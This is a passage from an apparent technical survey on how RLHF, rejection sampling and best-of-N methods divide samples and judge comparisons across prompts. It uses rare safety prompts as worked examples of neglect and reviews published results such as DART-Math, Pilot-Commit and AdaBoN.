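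Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, which makes the judge right with probability $1-1/N$. The chance that all $T$ draws are ordinary and all $T$ verdicts are right is then $(1-1/N)^{2T}$, which is at least $1-2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 comparisons, random sampling misses the odd prompt 90% of the time, and both of the proof's conditions hold 82% of the time. A few wrong verdicts would not usually correct the prediction for the odd prompt. If the developer adds a small penalty on large weights, as is common, the second weight stays at zero and the prediction stays wrong.

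The margin on the odd prompt is 9.2, so the judge would reject the policy's choice 9,999 times in 10,000. More comparisons on ordinary prompts do not reduce this error. Averaged over all the prompts, though, the shortfall is less than 0.001, so a developer who tracked only the average would see nothing wrong. The failure in the theorem is large because it is the shortfall on the policy's worst prompt.

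Active Preference Optimization, the alternative that Das and colleagues propose, always asks the judge about the most uncertain comparison. It measures uncertainty by

$$b = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s q_s(1-q_s)\,z_s z_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $q_s$ is the current estimate of the probability that the first response wins comparison $s$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. In the example, all prompts start out equally uncertain, so the first comparison is almost certainly on an ordinary prompt. That comparison reduces the uncertainty about the first weight, which leaves the odd prompt as the most uncertain one, and the algorithm chooses it next. If $a$ wins both comparisons, the fitted weights are exactly $\theta^*$. Two well-chosen comparisons thus succeed where 1,000 random ones usually fail.

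For the general case, Das and colleagues prove that the shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the weights. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(q(1-q))$ that the allowed weights can produce. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but $\kappa$ can be very large when some verdicts are close to certain, and it is about $10^8$ in their own example. With $T = 1{,}000$, $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ is about 630, although no policy can fall short by more than 9.2. This term alone drops below 9.2 only after more than four million comparisons, so the bound doesn't explain why the algorithm succeeds after two comparisons. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the particular problem and is close to a lower bound,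 but the remaining constant still depends on how extreme the preferences can be.

A method can also find the odd prompt without any early verdicts. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) chooses all the comparisons in advance from the features alone. It also measures performance on the worst prompt, and its upper and lower bounds match up to constants and logarithms. In the example above, an optimal design gives half of the 1,000 comparisons to the odd prompt and spreads the other half over the remaining 9,999. The advantage over random sampling here therefore comes from informative features, which a method can use with or without adapting to results.

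### When the features look ordinary

Suppose instead that the odd prompt has the same features as the others, but $a'$ is the better response. It might be a routine-looking question about a medicine dose where the usual helpful answer is dangerous for this patient. Neither method can tell it apart from the ordinary prompts. Even if the judge happened to evaluate it, one correct verdict would have little effect against hundreds from ordinary prompts, because a linear model must make the same prediction for prompts with the same features.

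A similar problem is known in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. *DEUCE* (2025) calls it the "missed cluster effect" when the algorithm neglects whole classes, or clusters within a class, and traces the observation to 2006 work on text classification. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) explains that if a cluster is missing from the initial labelled set, the classifier may still be confident about the labels of that cluster's examples, in which case an uncertainty-based rule never selects them. The paper also cites a 2011 warning by Attenberg and Provost that aggregate metrics conceal the gap.

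That evidence comes from earlier models, and the same review includes a contrary result. Mussmann and colleagues found in 2020 that uncertainty sampling far outperformed fixed data collection on pairwise tasks with extremely rare positives. Uncertainty sampling helps find rare cases when the model is uncertain about them. If the model is confidently wrong about messages in Wolof, for example, the method would allocate the budget to other prompts.

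### The pilot-sample trap

A rule that relies on a prompt's own results needs enough of them, though it doesn't need informative features. With four pilot samples, the disguised weapons request at $p = 0.02$ has a $0.98^4 \approx 92\%$ chance of yielding no acceptable response. The estimated pass rate and standard deviation are then both zero, so a variance rule that uses the raw estimate gives the prompt no more samples. If the rule never revisits the prompt, this exclusion lasts for the rest of the run.

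Even a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, which the variance rule should favor most, gets four identical verdicts one time in eight. A pilot would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one acceptable response to the weapons request.

These errors don't cancel out across prompts. A prompt whose estimate is too high gets more samples, which improve the estimate, but one whose estimate is too low gets none, so the error remains. The standard example in bandit theory is the greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far. Slivkins gives an exercise in which two arms each get a fixed number of initial pulls. The probability that the greedy rule then abandons the better arm for good is at least proportional to the gap between the arms. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows that if each arm gets one initial pull and exactly one succeeds,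 the rule pulls that arm forever and never returns to the others, because the successful arm's average can never fall back to zero.

Sharing information between prompts may not solve the problem. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that the greedy rule can get permanently stuck on a decoy even when the arms' rewards are related. A decoy is an arm that looks best under a wrong model of the rewards and whose own results never contradict that model.

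*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Pilot-Commit, a reinforcement learning method that treats prompts whose responses all fail differently from prompts whose responses all pass. In one configuration, each prompt gets 16 pilot rollouts, and prompts with a pilot pass rate between 0.125 and 0.75 get another 48. To qualify, the weapons request would need at least two acceptable responses out of 16, which happens 4% of the time. Otherwise the method defers it to the next pass through the data. The method permanently removes a prompt if all 16 pilot responses are acceptable, so the question about cleaning a bathroom, at $p = 0.999$, has a 98% chance of being removed after its first pilot.

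To justify permanently removing fully solved prompts, Kim and colleagues checked an ordinary GRPO run and found that 81.2% of the prompts fully solved in the second pass were still fully solved in the third, while the rest produced at least one failure. On mathematics, removal cut the number of rollouts per step by 23% and barely changed peak accuracy, which was 46.8%, compared with 46.9% without removal. But average accuracy on mathematics is a poor guide to the harm of removing a prompt on which a rare bad answer could lead someone to produce poisonous gas.

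Early failures can also make a solvable prompt look too hard. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), which trains a search agent that handles images and text, gave extra rollouts to prompts that looked too hard. In 17.7% of these cases, at least one later rollout was correct, so the prompt could contribute to training.

### Priors, forgetting and revisits

A simple remedy is to start with a prior, which is a distribution over the pass rate before any samples are drawn. If the prior treats every pass rate as equally likely, the estimate after four failures is 1/6 instead of zero. Under the variance rule, the prompt then gets about 75% as many samples as a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. After 16 failures, it still gets 46% as many. The drawback is that prompts with no realistic chance of success also get these samples.

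A prior helps less if the allocation rule penalises uncertainty. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) ranks prompts by the expected chance of a mixed group, averaged over the uncertainty in the pass rate. The paper includes a proof that if two prompts have the same average estimate, the one with the less uncertain pass rate scores higher. With eight rollouts, an unsampled prompt scores 0.78 under the uniform prior, so any prompt whose pass rate is known to lie between about 0.17 and 0.83 ranks above it. An upper confidence bound would instead give the unsampled prompt a bonus.

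The uniform prior also gives all unsampled prompts the same score, so Sha and colleagues replace it with one based on 16 responses from a smaller model. In their experiments, this cut the number of uniform-reward groups in the first ten steps by 55%, with similar final accuracy. But if the smaller model fails all 16 times on a prompt, the score is about 0.001. The method updates its estimates only for the prompts it selects, so an error in the prior can last for the whole run, even if the larger model would often succeed on that prompt.

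Qu and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which leaves some chance of returning to a neglected prompt. They randomly draw a plausible success rate for each prompt and choose the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. With a uniform prior, about 1% of a prompt's draws fall between 0.4 and 0.6 after eight failures. After 16 failures without any forgetting, the share drops to 0.02%.

Discounting old results would raise these chances again, but only if the discount also applies to prompts that the rule has stopped choosing. The algorithm by Qu and colleagues discounts a prompt's counts only when it selects that prompt, so the counts stay the same for prompts it no longer chooses. The scheduler in *CERO* discounts the counts of every prompt.

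Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$. If the true pass rate moves by at most $\delta$ per step, then with probability at least $1-2e^{-2k\eta^2}$,

$$\epsilon_t < \lambda(\epsilon_{t-1}+\delta) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2} + \eta,$$

where $k$ is the number of rollouts, $\lambda$ here is the share of the old counts that survives, and $\eta$ is an allowance for sampling noise. Applied over and over, the bound settles at $\tfrac12 + (\lambda\delta+\eta)/(1-\lambda)$. A developer who guessed 0.5 for every prompt would never be off by more than 0.5, so in the long run the theorem guarantees nothing better than that guess. The predictions were much better in practice, with a rank correlation above 0.5 between predicted and measured pass rates. Qu and colleagues measured this on the training batches, however, and so not on the prompts that the method had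 stopped choosing.

Revisiting prompts with fresh pilots avoids stale records but takes a lot of compute. In the configuration above, Pilot-Commit screens three prompts for each one it trains on, so each trained prompt takes 96 rollouts, 48 of them pilots, compared with 64 in ordinary GRPO. Six passes through the data, about as many as in one of Kim and colleagues' runs, would raise the weapons request's chance of getting through a 16-sample pilot at least once from 4% to 22%, assuming its pass rate didn't change.

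### What a floor costs

An allocation floor works even when the estimates are wrong. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sets a minimum and a maximum number of rollouts per prompt for each difficulty bin, while holding the average fixed. If the average is 16 and the floor is 2, the floor reserves 12.5% of the budget. It takes less than that away from other prompts, because many prompts would have received at least two rollouts anyway.

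With two samples per visit, the weapons request has a 4% chance of yielding an acceptable response, and the cleaning question has a 0.2% chance of yielding a failure. The main benefit of the floor is that the developer keeps getting new evidence, so a prompt that becomes easier during training can receive more samples later. A floor on rollouts within a batch also doesn't help prompts that never enter a batch.

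Floors for whole categories can take much less compute. In a pool of 100,000 prompts with 16 samples each, raising the five overdose messages in Wolof to 160 samples each would take 720 extra samples, or less than 0.05% of the sampling budget. But the developer has to know the category exists and be able to recognise prompts that belong to it. A floor based on difficulty doesn't require this knowledge, but because it ignores categories, it doesn't specifically protect this one.

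### Breadth against depth

Instead of drawing more responses to the five Wolof messages, a developer could write more prompts of the same kind. This is a choice between depth (more responses per prompt) and breadth (more prompts). Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that favors breadth. With $n$ prompts and $K$ rollouts for each, the sampling error in the measured average reward is at most proportional to

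$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

If all rollouts use the same amount of compute, the budget fixes $nK$ and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when $n$ is as large as possible, so the best choice is one rollout per prompt. With 80,000 samples, the bound for 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each is 1.9 times the bound for 80,000 prompts with one rollout each.

This changes if processing a prompt takes a lot of compute. A language model has to process the whole prompt before generating the first response, but it can reuse that computation for further responses. Let $\gamma$ be the compute needed to process the prompt divided by the compute needed to generate one response. Tang and colleagues show that the best number of rollouts per prompt is $\gamma^{2/3}$, or one if $\gamma$ is less than 1.

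If reading a long contract takes eight times as much compute as writing a short answer about it, the rule gives four answers per contract, but it still gives only one for a short question with a long answer.

Tang and colleagues also derive a version that accounts for variance, where the best number of rollouts per prompt is about $\sqrt{\gamma\,\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}/\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}$, again with a minimum of one. Here $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is the average variance in reward among responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of the average reward across prompts. More rollouts per prompt make sense when rewards vary a lot among responses to the same prompt but average rewards are similar across prompts.

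The bound concerns how accurately a developer can measure a fixed policy, and training has other requirements. GRPO gets no training signal from a single rollout per prompt, because it compares rollouts of the same prompt and needs their rewards to differ. The result applies better to rejection sampling. At a pass rate of 0.02, sampling one response to each of 100 different disguised requests yields two acceptable responses on average, the same as sampling 100 responses to one request. But the acceptable responses then come from different requests, so the model is less likely to learn a single wording.

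Breadth is most valuable for rare prompts, where it is also hardest to get. If the five Wolof messages are a random sample of such messages, the prompt-count term in Tang and colleagues' bound allows an error of 0.61 in the category's pass rate at 95% confidence, even with unlimited rollouts. Because a pass rate must lie between 0 and 1, a bound this loose is nearly useless.

### Limits that no allocation rule removes

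Sampling can only find responses that the model has a realistic chance of producing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. They compare the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi$ that responds well, and define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

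where $x$ is a random prompt and $y$ is the reference policy's response. Despite its name, a high value is bad: it is the share of good responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to give than the reference policy. Chen and colleagues prove that keeping this number low is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed with about $N$ samples.

At a pass rate of 0.02, the weapons request needs a few dozen samples to produce an acceptable response, so allocation matters. At a pass rate of one in a million, even the whole budget of 80,000 samples would have only an 8% chance of producing one. In that case, the developer would do better to write a refusal by hand or get one from another model.

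An average can also hide this problem. Chen and colleagues consider a model that learns the frequency of an event with true probability $p^*$. If the training set has $1/p^*$ examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the event, in which case the model assigns it zero probability and never produces it. By the definition above, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is then only $p^*$, which looks excellent when $p^*$ is small. A low overall value therefore does not guarantee anything about a particular rare case.

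The judge imposes another limit. If the judge is a trained reward model, Tang and colleagues bound its effect on the measured average reward by

$$C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $L$ is the judge's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's prompts and responses differ from that distribution. If the two differ only in the share of each category, $C^2$ is the sum of $s_c^2/t_c$, where $s_c$ is category $c$'s share of the samples and $t_c$ its share of the judge's training data.

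Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of the judge's training data, and an allocation floor brings it up to 5% of the samples. This raises $C$ from 1 to 1.84, so the bound on the judge's error grows by 84%. If the judge has never seen the category, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Giving a rare category more samples therefore makes the developer rely more on the judge where it had the least training. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to what the current policy produces, which would reduce $C$.

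### Three causes of neglect

If a kind of prompt is nearly absent from the training data, a developer could look for the cause by measuring pass rates on a subset of the pool, with several hundred samples per prompt, and rerunning the allocation rule with the better estimates. People could also recheck some of the judge's verdicts.

If the judge scores the prompts correctly and they still get few samples, the cause is the objective. More accurate estimates can make the neglect worse. With 16 pilot rollouts, the weapons request passes the lower threshold in Pilot-Commit 4% of the time. With 32, it passes only 0.4% of the time, because its true pass rate is well below the threshold and the estimate from a larger pilot is more reliable. The developer has to change what the rule optimises, for example by adding a severity weight or using a concave objective, or override the rule with a floor.

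If rare and hard prompts get enough samples once the estimates improve, they were missed because of estimation error. Priors, larger pilots, revisits and floors all help correct this. A severity weight alone may not, because the variance rule multiplies it by the estimated standard deviation, and the product is zero whenever that estimate is zero, however large the weight.

If people disagree with the judge's verdicts, the developer has to fix the judge before changing the allocation. A judge that scores only helpfulness would accept the 98 responses in 100 that give weapons instructions and reject the two refusals. The prompt would then look almost solved, and Pilot-Commit would have a 72% chance of removing it after a single pilot. With rejection sampling, a floor would do more damage than neglecting the prompt, because nearly every extra sample would add another set of weapons instructions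 to the training data.

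## Experiments on supervised data and best-of-N selection

Under uniform allocation, rejection sampling yields few training examples from hard prompts. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect and proposed a remedy that later work has mostly either extended or disputed. It examined MetaMathQA, a public dataset based on MATH, for which GPT-3.5 had answered every training question the same number of times. MATH is a collection of competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. At Level 5, the hardest, 51.1% of the questions received no correct new response. Level 5 is the largest level in MATH, but it supplied only 10.5% of the examples. Most of this problem was hidden in the overall results, where 82.8% of questions received at least one correct new response.

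A generator that is better at mathematics narrows the gap but does not close it. Tong and colleagues also sampled equally from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics, and covered 99.6% of Level 1 questions but only 62.9% of Level 5 questions.

### More samples for harder questions

Tong and colleagues tried two schemes. The first, which they call "Uniform", samples each question until it has 40 correct responses, so harder questions generally get more samples. The second sets a target number of correct responses proportional to the question's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions, and every question gets at least one. Both schemes cap the number of samples per question, and a question that reaches the cap keeps whatever correct responses it has.

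If a developer applied these schemes to refusals, the disguised weapons request, which has a pass rate of 0.02, would need about 2,000 samples on average under the first scheme and 9,400 under the second. The question about cleaning a bathroom, which has a pass rate of 0.999, would need about 40 under the first and usually one under the second.

Both schemes raised success coverage at Level 5 to 99.1%. Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned four base models on about 590,000 examples from each scheme, and on the same number from equal sampling. The table gives percent accuracy for equal sampling, the first scheme and the second scheme, in that order. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

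| Base model | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 / 45.3 / 46.6 | 81.7 / 82.5 / 81.1 | 35.2 / 38.7 / 39.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 | 82.3 / 82.6 / 81.1 | 34.3 / 37.4 / 38.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 / 52.9 / 53.6 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 86.8 | 48.3 / 49.2 / 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 / 54.9 / 56.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 / 89.6 | 48.5 / 49.1 / 49.3 |

The two stronger base models gained only about one point on average. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what the training questions could teach, in which case new questions would help more than additional answers to the existing ones.

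The second scheme lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. It kept about 8.5 responses per GSM8K question, compared with 107 per Level 5 question. The loss was small, but it fell on the questions that the generator answered most reliably. That group would also include prompts on which failures are rare but dangerous.

The gains also differed between branches of mathematics. For Llama3-8B, the first scheme raised accuracy by 7.9 points in prealgebra but only 0.4 points in counting and probability. The second raised it by 5.1 and 4.6 points. A rule based only on difficulty doesn't control category coverage, so a developer who cares about a particular category has to measure it separately.

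### What the extra samples bought

These comparisons hold the size of the dataset fixed, but not the sampling budget. Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million samples, which took about 160 days on one A100 GPU. That is an average of about 10,000 samples for each of the roughly 15,000 questions in the two training sets. Uniform allocation with the same budget would also have found 40 correct responses for nearly every question with a pass rate comfortably above 0.4%. Discarding the surplus from easy questions would then have left almost the same dataset as the first scheme. The accuracy gains are therefore evidence for balancing the training data, which a developer can do with or without adaptive allocation.

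Adaptive allocation reduces the number of samples needed for balancing. With a cap of 2,048 samples per question, the first scheme reached its target for over 90% of questions using about 5 million samples. Uniform allocation would need 2,048 samples for every question, or about 31 million in total, to do equally well. The second scheme needed a cap of at least 8,000 samples per question and more than 15 million samples in total to reach its targets for 90% of questions. Tong and colleagues sampled well beyond this to get above 95%, and they suggest that 85% or 90% might have been enough.

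They also tested whether one correct response per question is enough. When the dataset is small, the second scheme leaves some easy questions with no responses unless each question is guaranteed at least one. This guarantee raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points for small datasets, and the benefit faded as the datasets grew. But adding one response for each hard question that equal sampling had missed did little to improve MATH accuracy. Success coverage is thus a reasonable target for easy prompts but a poor one for hard prompts, where the model seems to need many examples.

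Collecting many examples for a very hard prompt makes the quality of the data depend more on the judge. Tong and colleagues accept a response if its final answer is correct, but note that this does not guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem with correct reasoning once in 1,000 tries and guesses the right answer by luck five times in 1,000. About 33 of every 40 accepted responses would then contain bad reasoning. If the model instead solved the problem correctly half the time, with the same rate of lucky guesses, fewer than one in 40 would.

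Some developers avoid this risk by favouring prompts on which the model is consistent, as in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a 2026 model for robots and other physical agents. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) instead treats the problems that a model never solves as the most informative.

The training recipe for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* draws four samples for every query and favours queries whose retained responses agree on the final answer. All four samples are correct 66% of the time at a pass rate of 0.9, but only 6% of the time at 0.5. The filter therefore removes hard prompts along with lucky guesses. The recipe draws its queries from a pool balanced across task types, which helps preserve the mix of types, but the filter can still remove the hard prompts within each type.

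### Later work disagrees about the hardest prompts

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, also sample hard questions more, but with a simpler procedure. They draw two responses per question, then ten more for each question without a correct response, and then 100 more for each question that still has none. The weapons request would get about 90 samples on average and yield 1.8 acceptable responses, while the cleaning question would get two samples and yield two, so three rounds balance the data fairly well. Fine-tuning their first-stage model on the resulting data brought only marginal gains. They got better results by merging this data with their other training data and starting again from the base model.

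Tong and colleagues generated all their data with one fixed model. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, point out that this does not suit iterative training, where the model changes between rounds. Their method re-estimates pass rates and gradient sizes each round and divides samples among prompts to minimise gradient variance. On mathematics, training converged two to four times as fast as with uniform allocation. The method gives harder prompts more samples up to a point, but the number falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches zero. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) also updates its difficulty estimates during training, and reports better rejection-sampling results with less data.

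Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STaR*, challenge the focus on the hardest questions more directly. They estimated Qwen2.5-3B's pass rate on each problem from 100 samples, then trained the model on preference pairs made from its own correct and incorrect answers. Training only on problems with pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5% scored 0.2 points higher than training on all of them. Training only on harder problems or only on easier ones did significantly worse. When they spent the whole sampling budget on one of the three groups, the middle group again gave the best results.

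The practical method draws three pilot samples per problem out of an average budget of eight. A problem gets no more samples if all three answers are wrong and a second model gives the reasoning a low score, or if all three are right and the reasoning scores well enough. The remaining budget goes to the other problems. With the same number of samples, this method beat the best baseline by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three of the base models. The weapons request would fail all three pilots 94% of the time, and the second model's score would then determine whether it got more samples.

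Differences in sampling budget and training method help reconcile the two sets of results. Tong and colleagues could draw thousands of samples for a hard question and trained other models on a specialised model's output. Xiong, Xu and colleagues had about eight samples per problem and trained the model on its own output. They also paired each correct answer with a different incorrect one, so eight samples give an average of 2.9 pairs at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 0.4 at a pass rate of 0.05. With a small budget and this kind of training, hard problems supply little data, however useful each example might be.

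Other researchers write new problems instead of resampling old ones, which fits the suspicion that the questions had become the bottleneck. *QueST* (2025) trains a model to generate difficult programming problems, and reports better results than earlier methods with less supervised data, particularly on hard problems. *MagicBeanStalk* uses solvable problems that the model never gets right as seeds for new problems that require the same reasoning. The model must be able to solve the new problems, so a prompt with a pass rate of zero can shape the training data even though none of its own responses are accepted. For safety data, a developer could likewise use a disguised harmful request that always succeeds as a seed for easier variants.

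### Adaptive best-of-N

After training, a developer can also use best-of-N selection, which samples several responses to a user's prompt and shows only the one that a reward model or another judge scores highest. Dividing a sampling budget among users' prompts is nearly the same problem as dividing it among training prompts, so experiments on best-of-N selection also provide evidence about the allocation rules.

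Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, replace pilot samples with a small trained predictor. It takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and estimates how much each further sample would help. The next sample goes to the prompt with the largest predicted gain. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is the rule for finding at least one acceptable response, with a predicted pass rate in place of a measured one.

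In mathematics, the method matched equal sampling with 25–50% fewer samples when the budget averaged eight or more samples per problem. Programming was harder because the model failed every attempt on half of the problems. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a pass rate of 1%, the expected gain from another sample is still 0.5% after 60 failures, so the method keeps assigning it samples. At high budgets, this made the method worse than equal sampling. Damani and colleagues fixed this by sorting problems into bins and giving every problem in a bin the same number of samples.

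The budget determines which prompts get few samples. At the lowest budgets, most samples went to the problems that the predictor rated easy or medium, and at the highest budgets most went to the hard ones. The same pattern appears with the five prompts from the theory section. With 80 samples, this rule gives the weapons request 54, but with 18 or fewer it gives it none, because each sample has a larger expected gain elsewhere. Damani and colleagues allow zero samples in mathematics and programming, where the system can answer "I don't know", but require at least one in chat.

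The savings in chat were only 0–10%, and even perfect predictions would have saved just 15–25%. On a subset of only the prompts whose rewards varied most and least, the savings rose to 25–40%. Most ordinary chat prompts seem to benefit about equally from another sample, so adapting the number of samples to each prompt helps little.

Grading errors also affected the allocation. The first automatic grader for mathematics rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as 25/2 where the reference answer was 12.5. Some easy problems therefore looked impossible and received very few samples. Damani and colleagues added a language model as a second grader, which removed many of these errors but introduced a few false acceptances.

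Difficulty estimates that take little compute can also be misleading. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) tested a controller that relies on features such as a prompt's length, vocabulary and mathematical symbols. Compared with eight samples for every prompt, it cut samples by 10.8% and 14.5% for two models on MATH, but by only 1.4% and 3.9% on the easier GSM8K. Accuracy on MATH fell slightly, by 1.8 points for one of the models. Such a controller could wrongly rate a short message about an overdose as easy.

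### Favouring prompts that look solvable

In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2026) treat each question as an arm of a bandit, but aim for one correct answer per question instead of a high average reward. Their basic method draws one response per question in each round and drops a question once a response scores above a threshold. They prove that the budget their method needs to answer every question grows with the sum of $1/p$ over the questions, up to logarithmic factors. Under uniform allocation, the budget grows with the number of questions times the largest $1/p$. For the five example prompts, the sum is about 59 and the product is about 250.

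With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of eight samples per question, the method found a correct answer for 11.1 percentage points more of the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH questions, than equal sampling did. In that test, it used the true answers to decide when to stop sampling. When it instead used a reward model to decide when to stop and to choose the final answer, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.9%. Most alignment data has no answer key, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the method would help there.

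The reward model also changed which questions got the samples. Zuo and Zhu tested a smaller Llama model with an average budget of 32 samples per question, and counted a question as easy if the model could solve it within 32 samples. When they checked samples against the true answers, easy questions got an average of 6.5 samples and hard ones got 85. With the reward model, the averages were 23 and 51. A reward model can reject correct answers, which keeps easy questions running too long, or accept wrong ones, which stops hard questions too early.

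Zuo and Zhu then looked at 56 questions that the smaller model had failed to solve in 16 samples. Many of them remained unsolved after 500, so the basic method wasted much of its budget. A variant gives the next sample to the question with the highest value of

$$H + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples so far, $\lambda$ is set to 3, and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, which is high when they vary a lot. Unsolvable questions often produced incomplete or badly formatted responses and had low entropy, while solvable ones produced more varied answers. The variant therefore deliberately gives more samples to the solvable questions among the hard ones, and it found correct answers to more of them than the basic method did.

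This preference could be harmful for safety data. If a developer sorts responses to the weapons request into refusals and compliance, the entropy is only about 0.1, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The model complies so consistently that the request looks unsolvable. Giving up on such a prompt saves compute in a mathematics benchmark, but in safety training it may be the prompt for which the developer most needs a refusal from another source.

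### AdaBoN and its safety prompts

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) allocates samples in two stages. In the main experiments, each batch has five prompts and a budget of 600 samples, or 120 per prompt. Every prompt first gets 90 pilot samples. The method uses these to estimate the prompt's reward distribution and calculate how much further samples should raise its best reward. It then divides the remaining 150 samples to maximise the expected total of the five prompts' best rewards. The pilot works as a large allocation floor, since every prompt gets at least 75% of an equal share.

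Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a language model and a reward model on 50 batches from each of three datasets. They measured how often the total of the best rewards beat the total under equal sampling, counting a tie as half a win. Depending on the combination, the median win rate across batches was between 0.54 and 0.62 on AlpacaEval (general instructions), 0.53 and 0.60 on HH-RLHF (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness), and 0.49 and 0.61 on PKU-SafeRLHF (safety). One combination beat equal sampling on only 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF batches. Most prompts in that combination had reward distributions with a long lower tail, so more samples rarely found a much better response.

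A simpler rule that divided the last 150 samples in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards did no better than equal sampling on AlpacaEval, with median win rates of 0.48 to 0.50. This rule is designed for estimating averages, whereas best-of-N depends on how good the best responses are. A few terrible responses raise a prompt's standard deviation without improving its best response.

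The method gives fewer samples to prompts where it expects little further gain, and Raman and colleagues do not break these prompts down by topic. For individual prompts, the median chance of doing at least as well as equal sampling was only 0.51 to 0.52, so much of the benefit comes from larger gains on some prompts outweighing losses on others. Because the objective is a total across prompts, a more polished answer to one question can make up for a worse answer to a dangerous one.

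The safety results do not show that the method reduces harm. Reward models both select the responses and determine which allocation wins, and no person or separate classifier checks whether the selected responses are safe. A higher reward on a PKU-SafeRLHF prompt could come from a clearer refusal, a friendlier tone or a more complete answer to a harmful request.

### More samples give the judge more chances to be wrong

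Drawing many samples and keeping the best can also favour responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-N on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N has this problem when N is large. No one seems to have directly tested what happens when an adaptive rule concentrates samples on a few prompts, but a simple calculation suggests that those prompts are the most exposed to flaws in the reward model.

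Suppose 2% of responses to the weapons request are real refusals, and another 0.5% are harmful responses that the reward model scores above any refusal. Best-of-N selects a real refusal only if it draws at least one refusal and none of the misleading responses, which happens with probability

$$0.995^N - 0.975^N.$$

This is 26% at 16 samples and 51% at 54 samples, and it peaks at 54% with about 80 samples. It falls to 30% at 240 samples, the most AdaBoN could give one prompt in the main experiments. An adaptive rule that raises a prompt's allocation from 16 samples to 54 helps here, but one that goes much further does harm, even though the reward keeps rising throughout.

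If the developer instead uses rejection sampling and keeps every response above a threshold, one in five accepted responses is harmful at any N, so more samples increase the number of harmful examples but not their share. Stopping at the first accepted response, as Zuo and Zhu do, also keeps the share at one in five.

None of the best-of-N experiments trains a model on the selected responses. Damani and colleagues and Zuo and Zhu mostly aim for success coverage. When Tong and colleagues raised success coverage by adding one response for each missed hard question, the trained models barely improved on MATH. A model might learn more from a single good refusal than from a single solved competition problem, but testing this would require training on safety prompts.

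## Experiments on preference data

Preference training takes resources both to generate candidate responses and to judge pairs of them. With the ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline, Melikidze and colleagues test whether bandit rules can choose well which two of 30 responses to each prompt to send to a judge. The responses come from 30 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The pipeline estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between 20 small networks that predict the rewards. The judge, the language model Qwen3-235B, scores both responses, and the one with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. The networks train on these labels after each batch of 64 prompts.

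The rules can pick very different pairs from the same predictions. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have predicted rewards of 3.0 ± 0.3, 2.8 ± 0.3, 1.0 ± 1.5 and −2.0 ± 0.4.

- Double Thompson Sampling runs Thompson sampling until it has two different responses. It compares A with B.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, which is B and C.
- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS), a new rule, takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another. It compares D with A or B.
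- DeltaUCB, also new, picks the pair that could have the largest gap within the uncertainty, which is A and D.

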